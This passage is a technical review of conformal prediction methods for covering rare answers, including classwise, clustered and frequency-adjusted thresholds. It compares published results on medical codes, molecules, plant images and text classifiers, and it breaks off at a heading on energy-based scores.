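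Overall coverage on balanced data can also differ from coverage on the hospital's usual mix of patients. With the same threshold, overall coverage on the usual mix would be about 85%, because survivors would make up a larger share of the patients. If the hospital recalibrated on that mix, survivors' coverage would have to rise to at least 88% to meet the target, while coverage of deaths, the rarer outcome, would stay close to 100%. Auditors should therefore state whether the calibration and test data have the same proportions as the cases the system will be used on.

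An auditor can separate the effects of difficulty and rarity by comparing common and rare answers that the model recognises about equally well. If their coverage is similar, difficulty is the immediate cause of any coverage gap between other common and rare answers. Rarity may still have caused the difficulty, because the model saw few examples of rare answers in training. The auditor can also keep the model fixed, change how many calibration cases each answer contributes, and recalculate the threshold. Any resulting change in coverage comes from the answers' weight in calibration.

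### What language-model studies report

Few studies of language models include such figures. Ashby and colleagues list the measures used by 106 studies, and the average class coverage gap appears only once, for a system that describes relations between objects in images. Most studies report overall coverage and set size. Measurements of minority coverage are easier to find for tables, molecules and text classification. For example, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) found an average minority coverage of 30.5% at a 90% target.

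Mariya's study shows how little we can learn from the usual figures. It tested Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B on the English questions and 4,927 Arabic ones, at three error levels, with and without temperature scaling. Average coverage was within 0.6 points of the target in all 24 combinations, although accuracy ranged from 30.8% for Jais in Arabic to 56.1% for Qwen in English.

Mariya also gives Qwen's coverage by medical subject, which is less even. At a 90% target, it ranged from 81.2% (74 microbiology questions) to 96% in English, and from 78.3% (128 surgery questions) to 96% in Arabic. If we count each question once, the surgery shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. The microbiology shortfall is less certain because it is the lowest of many subjects. Mariya calls these results exploratory. *Mind the Gap* also breaks down its results for three 70-billion-parameter models by specialty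 and question type. Neither study gives coverage by the content of the answer.

The death certificates would allow a much better audit. Coutinho and colleagues built prediction sets at α = 0.10, and the large majority contained a single code. They report coverage at the level of chapters, blocks and full codes, but not separately for each code. A subset of 1,418 codes accounts for 96.2% of the test certificates, and more than 2,200 others share the remaining 3.8%. If the prediction sets missed every certificate with one of those rarer codes, they could still meet the 90% target, but macro-coverage would be at most 39%. We don't know whether this happened. The low macro recall and the many single-code sets make a large gap between overall coverage and macro-coverage plausible, but rare codes may have received larger sets.

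With 84,292 test certificates, the researchers could measure coverage separately for many of the codes. About a tenth of each code's certificates went into the test set, so a code with 200 certificates in the whole dataset would have around 20 test cases. Measuring coverage by code would be particularly useful for comparing the two kinds of model they tried. One gave every code a probability, while the other generated ten candidates and gave all other codes a probability of zero. The two had sets of similar size at the same overall coverage, but they may still differ in how often they miss rare codes.

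Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN*, come closer to a breakdown by frequency. Their system uses GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to assign standard drug codes to medication names from 22 clinical trials. The median code appeared only twice. They explain how to add conformal prediction but report coverage only for the system's uncalibrated candidate sets. For GPT-4o on the arthritis trials, at the most detailed level tested, these sets contained the right code 90.2% of the time for common drugs and 81.3% for uncommon ones.

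The overall figure was 82.3%, close to the one for uncommon drugs, even though common drugs make up 80% of the records. Seedat and colleagues counted each distinct combination of drug and route of administration once, however often it occurred. Weighted by records, the average would be about 88%. An auditor also has to choose whether to count distinct entries or records, because a threshold that gives 90% coverage of distinct entries may give a different coverage of records.

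## Giving each answer or group of answers its own threshold

With a single threshold, the common cases largely determine the score a rare answer needs. Classwise calibration, also known as Mondrian or label-conditional conformal prediction, instead gives each answer a threshold based only on its own calibration cases. This guarantees the target coverage for every answer. But an answer with too few calibration cases ends up in every prediction set, so much of the research is about how to pool rare answers with others.

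### The procedure and its guarantee

Classwise calibration splits the calibration set by correct answer. If answer y is correct for n of the calibration questions, its threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of its n scores on those questions. For a new question, the predictor compares each candidate's score with that candidate's own threshold.

In the earlier calibration set of 950 common cases and 50 rare ones, every rare score was higher than every common score. At a 90% target, the single threshold covered 94.8% of the common cases and none of the rare ones. Classwise calibration sets the common answer's threshold at the 856th smallest of its 950 scores and the rare answer's at the 46th smallest of its 50. Both answers then have coverage of about 90%.

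The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1−α, for every answer y

The proof is the same as for the standard procedure, applied to one answer at a time. It requires exchangeability only among cases with the same correct answer, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, a paper on classifying time series. Rare answers can therefore make up a larger share of the calibration set than of the questions users will ask.

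Separate thresholds make the sets larger. For the two diseases that no symptom distinguishes, the thresholds are 0.05 for the common disease and 0.95 for the rare one, so every set contains both. The sets grow less when the input helps the model distinguish the answers. In the example by Sadinle and colleagues, a measurement averages −1 in common cases and +1 in rare ones. Classwise calibration includes the common answer when the measurement is below 0.28 and the rare one when it is above −0.28. Coverage of the rare answer rises from 9% to 90%, coverage of the common one falls from 94% to 90%, and about 14% of the sets contain both.

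However, a set containing only the rare answer can be right far less than 90% of the time, even when coverage of the rare answer is 90%. Out of 10,000 cases in this example, 950 common ones and about 380 rare ones get a set that contains only the rare answer. Such a set is therefore right only about 29% of the time, and a doctor who treats it as a confident diagnosis will usually be wrong.

### How many cases an answer needs

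An answer has a usable threshold only if the required rank is no higher than the number of scores. Leaving out the rounding, which doesn't change the result, the condition is

(n+1)(1−α) ≤ n

which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1

An answer therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, its threshold is infinite, so every set includes it. This satisfies the guarantee, because the answer has 100% coverage, but it makes the sets too large to be useful when there are many such answers. If 300 answers fall below the minimum, every set has at least 300 members.

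Earlier tests of classwise calibration had used at most ten classes. In 2023, Ding and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, which has 1,000. With an average of ten calibration images per class, the prediction sets contained 354 classes on average, compared with 1.9 for a single threshold. When the average is ten, random sampling leaves about a third of the classes with fewer than nine images, and these classes account for nearly all of the increase.

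With an average of 20 images per class, almost every class had a finite threshold, but the sets still contained 23 classes on average. When a class has so few images, its threshold is its highest or second-highest score, so one badly misjudged image can add the class to many sets where it doesn't belong. With 75 images per class, the average set size fell to 4.2.

The problem is worse for most real lists of answers, because their frequencies vary more than those of ImageNet's roughly balanced classes. If an answer is right once in 10,000 cases, we need 90,000 calibration cases to get nine examples on average, and about 144,000 to have a 95% chance of getting at least nine. In the Portuguese death-certificate data, more than 2,200 rare codes shared about 3,200 of the 84,292 test certificates. If a calibration set of the same size had the same mix, at most 355 of those codes could have nine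 or more cases. Classwise calibration would put the remaining codes, more than 1,800 of them, in every prediction set.

Rare answers with fewer calibration cases than the minimum can be given a lower coverage target. Four cases are enough for an 80% target, and n cases can support a target of at most n/(n+1). Another option is to include borderline candidates at random, so that coverage equals the target exactly instead of exceeding it. With a 90% target, an answer with no calibration cases then enters 90% of the sets instead of all of them, so 300 such answers still add an average of 270 candidates to each set. Ding and colleagues found that randomisation made classwise coverage more even but left the sets too large to be practical.

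### How coverage varies between calibration sets

A threshold set from nine cases is finite but unreliable. As with the standard procedure, the true coverage varies between calibration sets. For a single answer with n calibration cases and a threshold at rank k, it follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. The table gives the results for a 90% target.

| Calibration cases for the answer | Rank of the threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that true coverage is below 80% |
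|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 13% |
| 20 | 19th | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 7% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 2% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 0.2% |

Suppose a system has 1,000 possible answers with 20 calibration cases each. After one calibration, we should expect about 70 answers to have true coverage below 80%, even though the guarantee holds for every answer. Those answers stay badly covered until someone recalibrates the system with new data. A single threshold avoids this problem because it uses all 20,000 cases, but it doesn't adjust to individual answers. Pooling is meant to keep some of the benefit of using more cases and some of the adjustment to individual answers.

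### Clustering answers with similar scores

If two answers have similar distributions of nonconformity scores, they need similar thresholds, and their cases can be combined to estimate one. Ding and colleagues introduced clustered conformal prediction on this basis. It works as follows:

1. Randomly divide the calibration set into two parts, one for forming clusters and one for setting thresholds.
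2. In the first part, describe each answer by a few quantiles of its scores: the levels that 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and a share 1−α of the scores fall below.
3. Group answers with similar quantiles using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, giving more weight to answers with more cases.
4. In the second part, combine the scores of all the answers in a cluster and compute one threshold for them.

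The user has to choose how to divide the data and how many clusters to form. Ding and colleagues suggest a rule that leaves at least about 150 cases per cluster for setting the threshold. With 1,000 answers, the rarest of which has nine cases, the rule puts 93% of the data into the first part and forms four clusters.

An answer with fewer than nine cases in the first part (19 for a 95% target) has too few scores for step 2, so it goes into a fallback group instead of a cluster. The method gives this group the common threshold, computed from all the cases in the second part. The rarest answers therefore get essentially the same treatment as in the standard procedure.

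Pooling weakens the guarantee for the other answers. Each cluster has at least 90% coverage averaged over its cases, so the more common answers in a cluster again count for more. An answer that makes up no more than 10% of its cluster's cases could be missing from every set without the cluster's coverage falling below 90%.

Ding and colleagues prove a stronger result for clusters whose answers have similar scores. If the share of scores at or below any given threshold differs by at most ε between any two answers in a cluster, every answer in the cluster has coverage of at least 1−α−ε. This holds because the cluster's coverage is an average over its answers, and no answer can be more than ε below that average. With ε = 0.05 and a 90% target, each answer has at least 85% coverage. If the score distributions are identical, ε is zero and each answer has coverage of at least 1−α. In practice we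 don't know ε, and a dozen scores per answer are too few to estimate it well.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on four image collections. The table shows results for two of them, ImageNet and iNaturalist, using the LAC score and a 90% target. iNaturalist contains plant and animal photographs in 663 classes of very unequal size. Each cell gives the average class coverage gap in percentage points, followed by the average set size.

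| Collection and average calibration images per class | One threshold | Classwise | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 | 5.2; 1.9 | 7.7; 354 | 4.9; 2.5 |
| ImageNet, 20 | 5.2; 1.9 | 5.4; 23.0 | 3.9; 2.7 |
| ImageNet, 75 | 5.2; 1.9 | 2.8; 4.2 | 2.8; 2.7 |
| iNaturalist, 10 | 7.0; 3.1 | 8.7; 469 | 6.9; 3.1 |
| iNaturalist, 20 | 7.0; 3.1 | 7.8; 364 | 6.4; 3.4 |
| iNaturalist, 75 | 7.0; 3.2 | 4.8; 55.3 | 5.3; 3.8 |

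When classes had 20 or more images on average, clustering made coverage more even and enlarged the prediction sets very little. With an average of ten images, it barely helped, especially on iNaturalist, where many classes had too few images to cluster. The coverage gap is also an average over all classes, so it doesn't show whether coverage improved for the rarest ones. Ding and colleagues had removed every iNaturalist class with fewer than 250 images so that they could measure coverage reliably, so the test excludes the classes that are rarest in the world.

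Changing the score can sometimes narrow the coverage gap more than clustering does. With ten images per ImageNet class, a single threshold with the RAPS score had a gap of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for clustering with LAC, but its sets were larger, averaging 5.2 classes instead of 2.5. RAPS evens out coverage between easy and hard cases, and the difference between those cases accounts for much of the variation in coverage when classes are about equally common.

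Based on these results, Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most answers have fewer than about ten cases, and clustering when the average is about 20 to 75. Above 75, clustering still works well, and classwise calibration is an option if the answers are about equally common. When even the rarest answer has 100 cases, they recommend classwise calibration, even if some answers are much more common than others. They warn that these boundaries come from their experiments and depend on the data and the score.

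### Grouping answers by what they mean

Many lists of answers are already grouped, as medical codes are into chapters and blocks. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes* (Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of structure to decide which answers to pool. Each diagnosis with at least ten calibration cases gets its own threshold. A diagnosis with fewer uses a threshold computed from all the cases in its group, so even a diagnosis with no calibration cases gets a threshold if its group has some. The group can be a body system, such as the respiratory system, or one of five levels of severity assigned with the help of medical professionals.

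The group threshold depends on all the group's cases, including those of common diagnoses that have their own thresholds. In the paper's illustration, rheumatic chorea accounts for 3 of the 32 calibration cases in its group, and two heart conditions that are more common account for the rest. Since 3 out of 32 is less than 10%, the group can reach 90% coverage even if the sets miss every case of rheumatic chorea. A diagnosis that uses the group threshold therefore has no coverage guarantee of its own. The method works to the extent that diagnoses in the same group need similar thresholds, and there is no strong reason to expect all respiratory diseases, for example, to be equally hard to recognise.

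Papaioannou and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They removed admission notes that named the diagnosis, then used the remaining ones to predict each patient's main diagnosis on discharge. The model, ProtoPatient, is a transformer that turns a note into a list of numbers and compares it with a learned prototype for each diagnosis. The distance to the prototype is the nonconformity score. They built three datasets, with 356, 423 and 1,054 diagnoses, and repeated each experiment with 50 random calibration sets of 1,000 cases.

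With so few cases, most diagnoses have no calibration data. In the largest dataset, about 313 of the 1,054 diagnoses appeared in a typical calibration set, and only about 17 had ten or more cases. The next table gives macro-coverage at a 90% target, followed by average set size. The last row shows a rule without a guarantee. It adds diagnoses from the most probable down until their temperature-scaled probabilities add up to 90%.

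| Method | 356 diagnoses | 423 diagnoses | 1,054 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 55.1%; 12.0 | 66.6%; 17.0 | 61.7%; 27.9 |
| Clustered | 55.2%; 12.0 | 66.5%; 16.9 | 61.7%; 27.8 |
| Grouped by severity | 60.2%; 17.0 | 67.0%; 18.4 | 64.0%; 33.9 |
| Grouped by body system | 65.5%; 33.2 | 71.8%; 31.0 | 67.0%; 67.8 |
| Most probable first | 64.1%; 17.3 | 70.2%; 21.9 | 64.5%; 34.6 |

The clustered method gave almost the same results as a single threshold, because nearly all the diagnoses ended up in the fallback group. Grouping by body system raised macro-coverage by 5 to 10 points but made the prediction sets roughly two to three times as large. For diagnoses that appeared fewer than ten times in the calibration set, this grouping raised average coverage from 72–79% to 78–83%, still well short of the target. Requiring 20 cases instead of ten for a separate threshold made almost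 no difference. Doubling the calibration set to 2,000 cases mainly made the prediction sets smaller.

It is not clear that grouping produced the gain. The rule that adds the most probable diagnoses first came within 3 points of the macro-coverage of grouping, with much smaller sets. In the largest dataset, lowering α for a single threshold also covered rare diagnoses better than grouping did, with about the same number of candidates. A single threshold with a 90% target gave 61.7% macro-coverage with sets of 27.9 diagnoses, while grouping by body system with an 80% target gave 49.9% with sets of 26.1.

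The paper instead emphasises a comparison with classwise calibration, which had a macro-coverage of only 24% to 39%. That comparison is misleading because the researchers excluded from the sets any diagnosis absent from the calibration data. The usual rule would give each of these diagnoses an infinite threshold and 100% coverage. The sets for the largest dataset would then contain more than 1,000 diagnoses, so the baseline would fail because of the size of its sets rather than low coverage.

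Another response to large sets, besides pooling, is to retrain the model. In *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) penalize set size separately for each class and adjust the penalties automatically during training. They report smaller sets on image and text classification. Retraining can reduce how much the sets must grow to cover a hard answer, but an answer still needs nine calibration cases for its own threshold at a 90% target. Other methods leave the model unchanged and set each answer's threshold between the one calculated from its own cases and the one common to all answers.

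### Results when there are only two answers

Classwise calibration works best when there are few possible answers and each has enough cases. The July 2026 benchmark *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* tested it on 15 tabular datasets on problems such as card fraud, loan defaults and machine failures. Each task had two possible answers, and the rarer one made up 0.17% to 30% of cases. The researchers ran every combination of seven model types and three treatments of the model's probabilities ten times on each dataset, for 3,150 runs in total.

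At a 90% target, average coverage of the rarer answer rose from 30.5% with one threshold to 92.2% with classwise calibration. Keeping one threshold and changing the score raised it to only 55.6% with APS and 48.7% with RAPS. The largest improvement among the paper's case studies was in predicting air-pressure system failures in trucks, where failures made up 1.7% of cases. With gradient-boosted models, coverage of failures rose from 0.8% to 89.8%.

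Average set size rose from 1.04 to 1.36, a large change when a set can hold at most two answers. The paper's decision rule sends a case to a human reviewer unless its set contains exactly one answer. The share of cases sent to review rose from 12.5% to 38.3%, so an organisation would have to review about three times as many. The paper also says that isotonic regression, a way of correcting the model's probabilities, makes the classwise sets smaller, but its table shows larger sets with it for every family of models listed.

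The drug-screening study by Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, also from July 2026, found the same pattern on four datasets of molecules. They trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on half of each dataset, used a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing, and set a 90% target. The results are averages over ten random splits.

| What the model predicts | Share of the rarer answer | Its coverage with one threshold | Its coverage with classwise calibration | Change in average set size |
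|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking of the enzyme BACE | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 to 1.23 |
| Entry into the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 to 1.26 |
| A cellular stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 to 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 to 1.75 |

When the two answers were almost equally common, classwise calibration changed nothing. As one became rarer, its coverage with a single threshold fell further, and correcting it required larger sets. On the clinical-trial data, about three-quarters of the corrected sets contained both answers, so they gave the user no information. The coverage of 94.6% is above the target partly because the sample is small. With about 28 toxic compounds for calibration, the threshold is the 27th smallest score, which gives an expected coverage of 93%.

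The correction also worked with other models. On the data about whether molecules enter the brain, it raised coverage of the rarer answer from 63.3% to 90.9% for a neural network that takes a molecule's structure as a graph. For ChemBERTa, a language model that processes molecules written as text, coverage rose from 72.4% to 90.1%. With the random forest and the APS score, it rose from 74.6% to 89.1%.

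Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov then ran a harder test on molecules whose core structures were absent from the training and calibration data. This deliberately breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies. Coverage of the rarer answer averaged 61.3% with one threshold and 94.1% with classwise calibration. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of change in one dataset.

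The paper's figures for entry into the brain suggest that larger sets are more frequent for molecules with the common answer, contrary to its claim that they are concentrated on the hard class. Only 13% of the molecules with the rarer answer got a set containing neither answer or both. Since the average set size overall was 1.26, about 30% of the molecules with the common answer must have had both answers in their sets. This makes sense because a more lenient threshold for the rare answer adds it to the sets for common cases as well as rare ones. Better coverage of rare cases therefore mostly adds candidates to the sets for common ones.

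### Why the results on text are weaker

Vellore and Jha tested classwise calibration on transformer text classifiers with 4 million to 355 million parameters. Their framework, CONFIDE, uses the score based on distances to training examples. On the true-or-false questions of BoolQ, giving each answer its own threshold substantially raised coverage of "false" for BERT-tiny and brought coverage of both answers closer to the target. Coverage still fell short at low error levels, which users normally choose. On CoLA, the test of acceptable English, the coverage gap between the two answers also narrowed for BERT-tiny but did not close. With the larger RoBERTa-base, coverage on CoLA rose above the target.

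The worst result came from the largest model, RoBERTa-large, on CommitmentBank, a dataset with only about 250 training examples. The model has to decide whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The neutral label is both vague and rare in this dataset, and its coverage stayed below 50% at every error level, even with classwise calibration.

These shortfalls are surprising, because classwise calibration should reach its target no matter how poor the model is. Vellore and Jha blame internal representations that don't separate the answers well and violations of exchangeability, which they link to class imbalance and drift in the data. A difference between the calibration and test data could lower coverage. But imbalance alone doesn't violate exchangeability, and poor representations should make the sets larger, not less reliable.

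A lack of calibration cases doesn't explain the result for "neutral" either, because at a low enough error level any answer's threshold is infinite and its coverage has to be 100%. Coverage below 50% at every level tested suggests that the implementation departed from the standard procedure, unless the researchers didn't test levels that low. Either way, the result doesn't show that the guarantee fails for text.

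The evidence is also less precise than for tables and molecules. Vellore and Jha mostly plot the classwise results as curves and don't list each answer's coverage and set size at a given target, so we can't say how much coverage the user gains for each extra candidate. BoolQ and CoLA have two possible answers each and CommitmentBank has three, so none of these tasks resembles choosing from a long list of diagnoses. The MIMIC experiments use text and include hundreds of rare answers, but they compared pooling with an unusual version of classwise calibration.

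The method doesn't suit some common language-model tasks. Separate thresholds for exam letters can correct a model's preference for option C, but they can't ensure that rare diagnoses are included reliably. Nor can any threshold add an answer that the model never sampled. The natural test would be a generative model that chooses from a long, fixed list of recurring answers, like the models that coded the Portuguese death certificates, but none of the studies described here tried classwise calibration on one.

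## Adjusting scores and thresholds for how common an answer is

With separate thresholds, an answer that has too few calibration cases enters every prediction set. Newer methods avoid this by accounting for how often each answer occurs. They still guarantee marginal coverage, but make it easier for rare answers to enter the sets or harder for common ones. None guarantees a level of coverage for any particular rare answer.

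### Dividing the model's probability by the answer's frequency

In their 2025 paper on plant identification, Ding and colleagues propose a score called prevalence-adjusted softmax (PAS). It divides the model's probability for an answer by the share of cases in which that answer is right:

s(x, y) = −p̂(y|x) / p̂(y)

Here p̂(y|x) is the model's probability for answer y given question x, and p̂(y) is the frequency of y in the training data. Because of the minus sign, a higher score is worse, as usual. The user then runs the standard procedure with a single threshold.

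Suppose one answer is right in 95% of cases and the other in 5%, and for a new question the model gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. Dividing each probability by how often that answer is right gives 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 for the common answer and 0.20/0.05 = 4.0 for the rare one. The rare answer now ranks first, although its probability is still only a quarter of the common answer's, because it is four times as probable as usual, while the common answer is slightly less probable than usual.

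This ranking is the best one for macro-coverage, which gives every answer the same total weight. If 500 of 10,000 cases have the rare answer, covering one of them adds 1/500 to that answer's coverage. Covering one of the 9,500 common cases adds only 1/9,500 to the common answer's coverage. The expected gain from including a candidate is therefore its probability divided by its frequency. With K possible answers,

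macro-coverage = (1/K) · E[ sum of p(y|X)/p(y) over the answers y in C(X) ]

Every candidate adds one to the set size, so including the candidates with the highest ratios first gives the most macro-coverage for a given average size. Ding and colleagues prove this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests. Their proof requires the true probabilities and frequencies, so sets built from estimates are only approximately optimal.

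The earlier example from Sadinle and colleagues, where a measurement averages −1 in common cases and +1 in rare ones, shows how much the score can matter. The next table compares three methods at a 90% target, using the true probabilities.

| Method | Coverage of the common answer | Coverage of the rare answer | Macro-coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, LAC score | 94% | 9% | 51% | 0.92 |
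| One threshold, PAS | 90% | 85% | 87% | 1.07 |
| Classwise calibration | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.14 |

PAS gives the rare answer most of the improvement that classwise calibration does, with smaller sets. But its macro-coverage is below 90%, because it guarantees only marginal coverage. Bhattacharyya and colleagues have since worked on guaranteeing macro-coverage.

PAS is equivalent to giving each answer its own minimum probability, proportional to its frequency. If the cutoff for the adjusted value is 0.5, an answer with a frequency of 10% needs a probability of at least 5%, and one with a frequency of 0.01% needs only 0.005%. Unlike classwise calibration, PAS doesn't estimate these minimums from each answer's own calibration scores, so it can set a usable minimum for an answer with no calibration cases.

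Using PAS amounts to assuming that the harm of a miss is inversely proportional to the answer's frequency, under the earlier rule that balances this harm against that of a longer list. That assumption may be wrong for a rare but harmless condition, so Ding and colleagues offer a weighted version, which multiplies each adjusted value by a weight that the user chooses. They tested it on plants by giving 33 at-risk species up to 1,000 times the weight of the others. As the weight increased, coverage of the at-risk species rose and the sets grew modestly, while coverage of the other species didn't noticeably change.

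### Mixing the single and classwise thresholds

PAS can reach high macro-coverage while a few answers do badly. For users who want good coverage of every answer, the same paper proposes starting from classwise calibration and softening it. Each answer's threshold is a weighted average:

threshold(y) = τ · classwise threshold(y) + (1−τ) · single threshold

The user chooses the mixing weight τ between 0, which gives the standard procedure, and 1, which gives classwise calibration. If an answer has too few cases for a finite classwise threshold, the method sets that threshold to 1 instead of infinity, since 1 is the highest possible LAC score.

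Suppose the single threshold is 0.90, so a candidate needs a probability of at least 10%. For an answer with no calibration cases, the mixed threshold is 0.95 at τ = 0.5, 0.99 at τ = 0.9 and 0.999 at τ = 0.99, so the answer needs a probability of at least 5%, 1% or 0.1%, respectively. It enters every set regardless of its probability only at τ = 1, which is classwise calibration. Lowering τ slightly below 1 can therefore make the sets much smaller.

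Mixing the two thresholds lowers the guaranteed marginal coverage from 1−α to 1−2α, for example from 90% to 80%. The mixed threshold is never below the lower of the two original thresholds, so the set can miss the right answer only if that answer's score exceeds at least one of them. The score exceeds each threshold with probability at most α, so it exceeds at least one with probability at most 2α.

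Ding and colleagues construct an example that nearly reaches this limit. A common answer is right in 90% of cases, with a score of 0 in nine-tenths of them and 0.5 in the rest. A rare answer is right in the other 10% of cases and always scores 1. The single threshold is 0.5, while the classwise thresholds are 0 for the common answer and 1 for the rare one. Any mixture that gives weight to both the single and classwise thresholds misses every rare case and the common cases that score 0.5, so marginal coverage is 81%. The rare answer's coverage is zero even at τ = 0.99, although classwise calibration would cover it every time. Mixing thresholds therefore preserves no part of the classwise guarantee for a particular answer.

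This example depends on scores that take only a few values and differ sharply between answers. On the real data the researchers tested, marginal coverage stayed at or above 90%. They suggest choosing τ to give a desired average set size on the calibration data. Strictly speaking, using the calibration data twice breaks exchangeability, but they still expect reasonable results.

The paper also describes a variant that keeps the full 1−α guarantee. It computes each answer's threshold from all the calibration cases, giving more weight to cases whose right answers are about as frequent in training as that answer. A second calibration on held-out data (5,000 examples in the experiments) then restores the target coverage. This variant did no better than the simpler mixture. Weighting by frequency worked better than weighting by the similarity of the answers' calibration scores, probably because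 a few scores per answer are too noisy to compare reliably.

### Results on plant and animal photographs

Ding and colleagues tested both methods on two image collections with very uneven class sizes: Pl@ntNet-300K, with 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018, with 8,142 species. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, as the underlying model. By chance, 105 of the Pl@ntNet species and 606 of the iNaturalist species had no calibration images. Each cell in the table gives three numbers, all at a 90% coverage target: macro-coverage, the share of species with coverage of 50% or less, and the average set size.

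| Method | Pl@ntNet-300K | iNaturalist-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, LAC | 52.5%; 38.9%; 1.57 | 84.9%; 5.8%; 10.9 |
| Clustered | 51.3%; 39.8%; 1.57 | 84.5%; 5.9%; 8.4 |
| One threshold, PAS | 75.5%; 16.7%; 2.57 | 87.5%; 4.2%; 11.3 |
| Mixed, τ = 0.9 | 67.1%; 24.8%; 2.24 | 89.1%; 3.4%; 16.8 |
| Mixed, τ = 0.99 | 78.5%; 15.1%; 3.95 | 92.4%; 2.0%; 31.1 |
| Mixed, τ = 0.999 | 85.6%; 9.8%; 7.58 | 94.7%; 1.0%; 55.8 |
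| Classwise | 97.6%; 0%; 780 | 99.2%; 0%; 7,430 |

(The paper's text gives τ = 0.99 for the set sizes of 7.58 and 55.8, which its tables list under 0.999.)

On the plant collection, PAS raised macro-coverage by 23 points and added only one species to the average set. The number of species with coverage of 50% or less fell from 421 to 180. On iNaturalist, where a single threshold already covered most species well, PAS raised macro-coverage by less than three points. Mixing thresholds could raise it further on both collections, but the sets grew quickly.

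A simpler alternative is to keep the LAC score and lower α, which makes all the sets larger. In the hospital experiments described earlier, this worked better than pooling diagnoses by body system. On the photographs, however, PAS and mixed thresholds consistently gave a better combination of coverage and set size than lowering α. Training the classifier with focal loss, a method designed for uneven classes, did little to change how the methods compared. Combining PAS with mixed thresholds gave a small further improvement.

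Ding and colleagues also simulated users who choose one species from the set. An expert always recognises the right species if the set contains it, while a guesser picks at random. Classwise calibration worked well only when most choices were expert, because it produces very large sets, from which a guesser is unlikely to pick the right species. PAS worked well for every mix of expert and random choices, and raised accuracy for the worst-served species compared with a single LAC threshold.

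These averages don't show that PAS works for the very rarest species. White forsythia, an endangered shrub with four images in the data, had zero coverage both with a single LAC threshold and with PAS, although its PAS sets contained six species on average. One species is weak evidence, and many others are hard to assess because 69% of the plant species and 90% of the iNaturalist species have fewer than ten test images. Overall results were similar on smaller versions of the collections with 100 test images for every species, but the researchers had to remove the rarest species to make these versions.

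### Penalising common answers

Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, make low-ranked common answers harder to include. Their method, Tail-Aware Conformal Prediction (TACP), sorts the answers from most to least frequent. It defines the common group as the smallest group of answers that accounts for a chosen share of cases, such as 50%, and treats all the others as rare. It then adds a penalty to the scores of common answers only:

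s_TACP(x, y) = s(x, y) + λ · max(0, rank(y) − k)

The rank is the answer's position when the model orders the candidates by probability. The user chooses λ and k. With λ = 1 and k = 2, a common answer in fifth place with a probability of 0.03 scores 3.97, which is its LAC score of 0.97 plus a penalty of 3. A rare answer with the same rank and probability keeps its score of 0.97. The penalty removes some common answers from the sets, so the threshold has to rise to maintain marginal coverage. The higher threshold admits more rare answers.

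TACP has the usual marginal guarantee. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for some value of k, coverage of the common group exceeds coverage of the rare group by no more than it does under the standard procedure. This result is weak because it can hold without any improvement. If k is the total number of answers, the penalty is always zero and TACP is identical to the standard procedure. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum coverage for the rare group.

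The case for TACP therefore depends on experiments. Liu and colleagues tested it on uneven versions of two image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, against the standard procedure and a procedure with a separate threshold for each of the two groups. The table shows the difference in coverage between the groups, in percentage points, followed by the average set size. The target is 90%, the score is LAC, and the common group accounts for half the cases.

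| Collection (largest class ÷ smallest class) | One threshold | One threshold per group | TACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (50) | 4.9; 6.2 | 1.6; 6.4 | 0.7; 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100-LT (100) | 6.4; 7.1 | 1.7; 7.4 | 0.8; 7.9 |
| ImageNet-LT (8.3) | 7.5; 14.8 | 1.3; 17.7 | 0.8; 19.2 |
| ImageNet-LT (25) | 7.5; 15.4 | 2.0; 17.2 | 1.2; 17.9 |

TACP nearly eliminates the difference in coverage between the two groups, but using a separate threshold for each group removes most of it with slightly smaller sets and guarantees the target coverage for each group. If the researchers split the available images evenly between calibration and testing, chance alone would produce a difference of about one to two points with separate thresholds, so there may be little left for TACP to improve.

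The problem was also mild to begin with, since a 6.4-point difference between groups of equal weight means coverage of about 93% for the common group and 87% for the rare one. In the more uneven version of CIFAR-100, the rare group contains roughly 85 of the 100 classes, so its average coverage can hide low coverage of the rarest classes, just as marginal coverage does.

To address this, Liu and colleagues offer a "soft" version that drops the two groups and makes each answer's penalty proportional to its frequency. With the LAC score, it lowered the average class coverage gap on the more uneven ImageNet data from 18.9 to 16.0 points, but raised the average set size from 15.3 to 37.6. With APS, it lowered the gap from 19.0 to 15.9 points and kept the sets about the same size.

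We can't conclude much from these gaps, because the dataset has only 2,453 test images for 1,000 classes. Even if true coverage were 90% for every class, chance alone would make the average gap 18 points with one test image per class and about 16 with two.

### Energy-based scores

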